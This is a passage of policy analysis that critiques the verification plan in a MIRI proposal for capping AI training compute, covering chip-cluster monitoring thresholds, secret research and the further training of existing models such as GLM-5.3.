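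Verification is the weakest part of the plan. MIRI proposes monitoring clusters equivalent to 16 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips. It calculates that a cluster of that size would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give inspectors a chance to find it. But the same cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not monitor groups of 16 chips reliably. Research is even harder to police, because a new method can begin as a few pages of mathematics and a small experiment. If secret research continued, *f* would stay high for the people most willing to break the agreement.

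The proposal also does little about abilities that have already spread. People could keep GLM-5.3 and every other model from before the agreement, and could legally train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. That might be enough to make a model considerably better at hacking, since Z.ai produced GLM-5.3's gains by post-training alone, though it has not disclosed how much compute it used.
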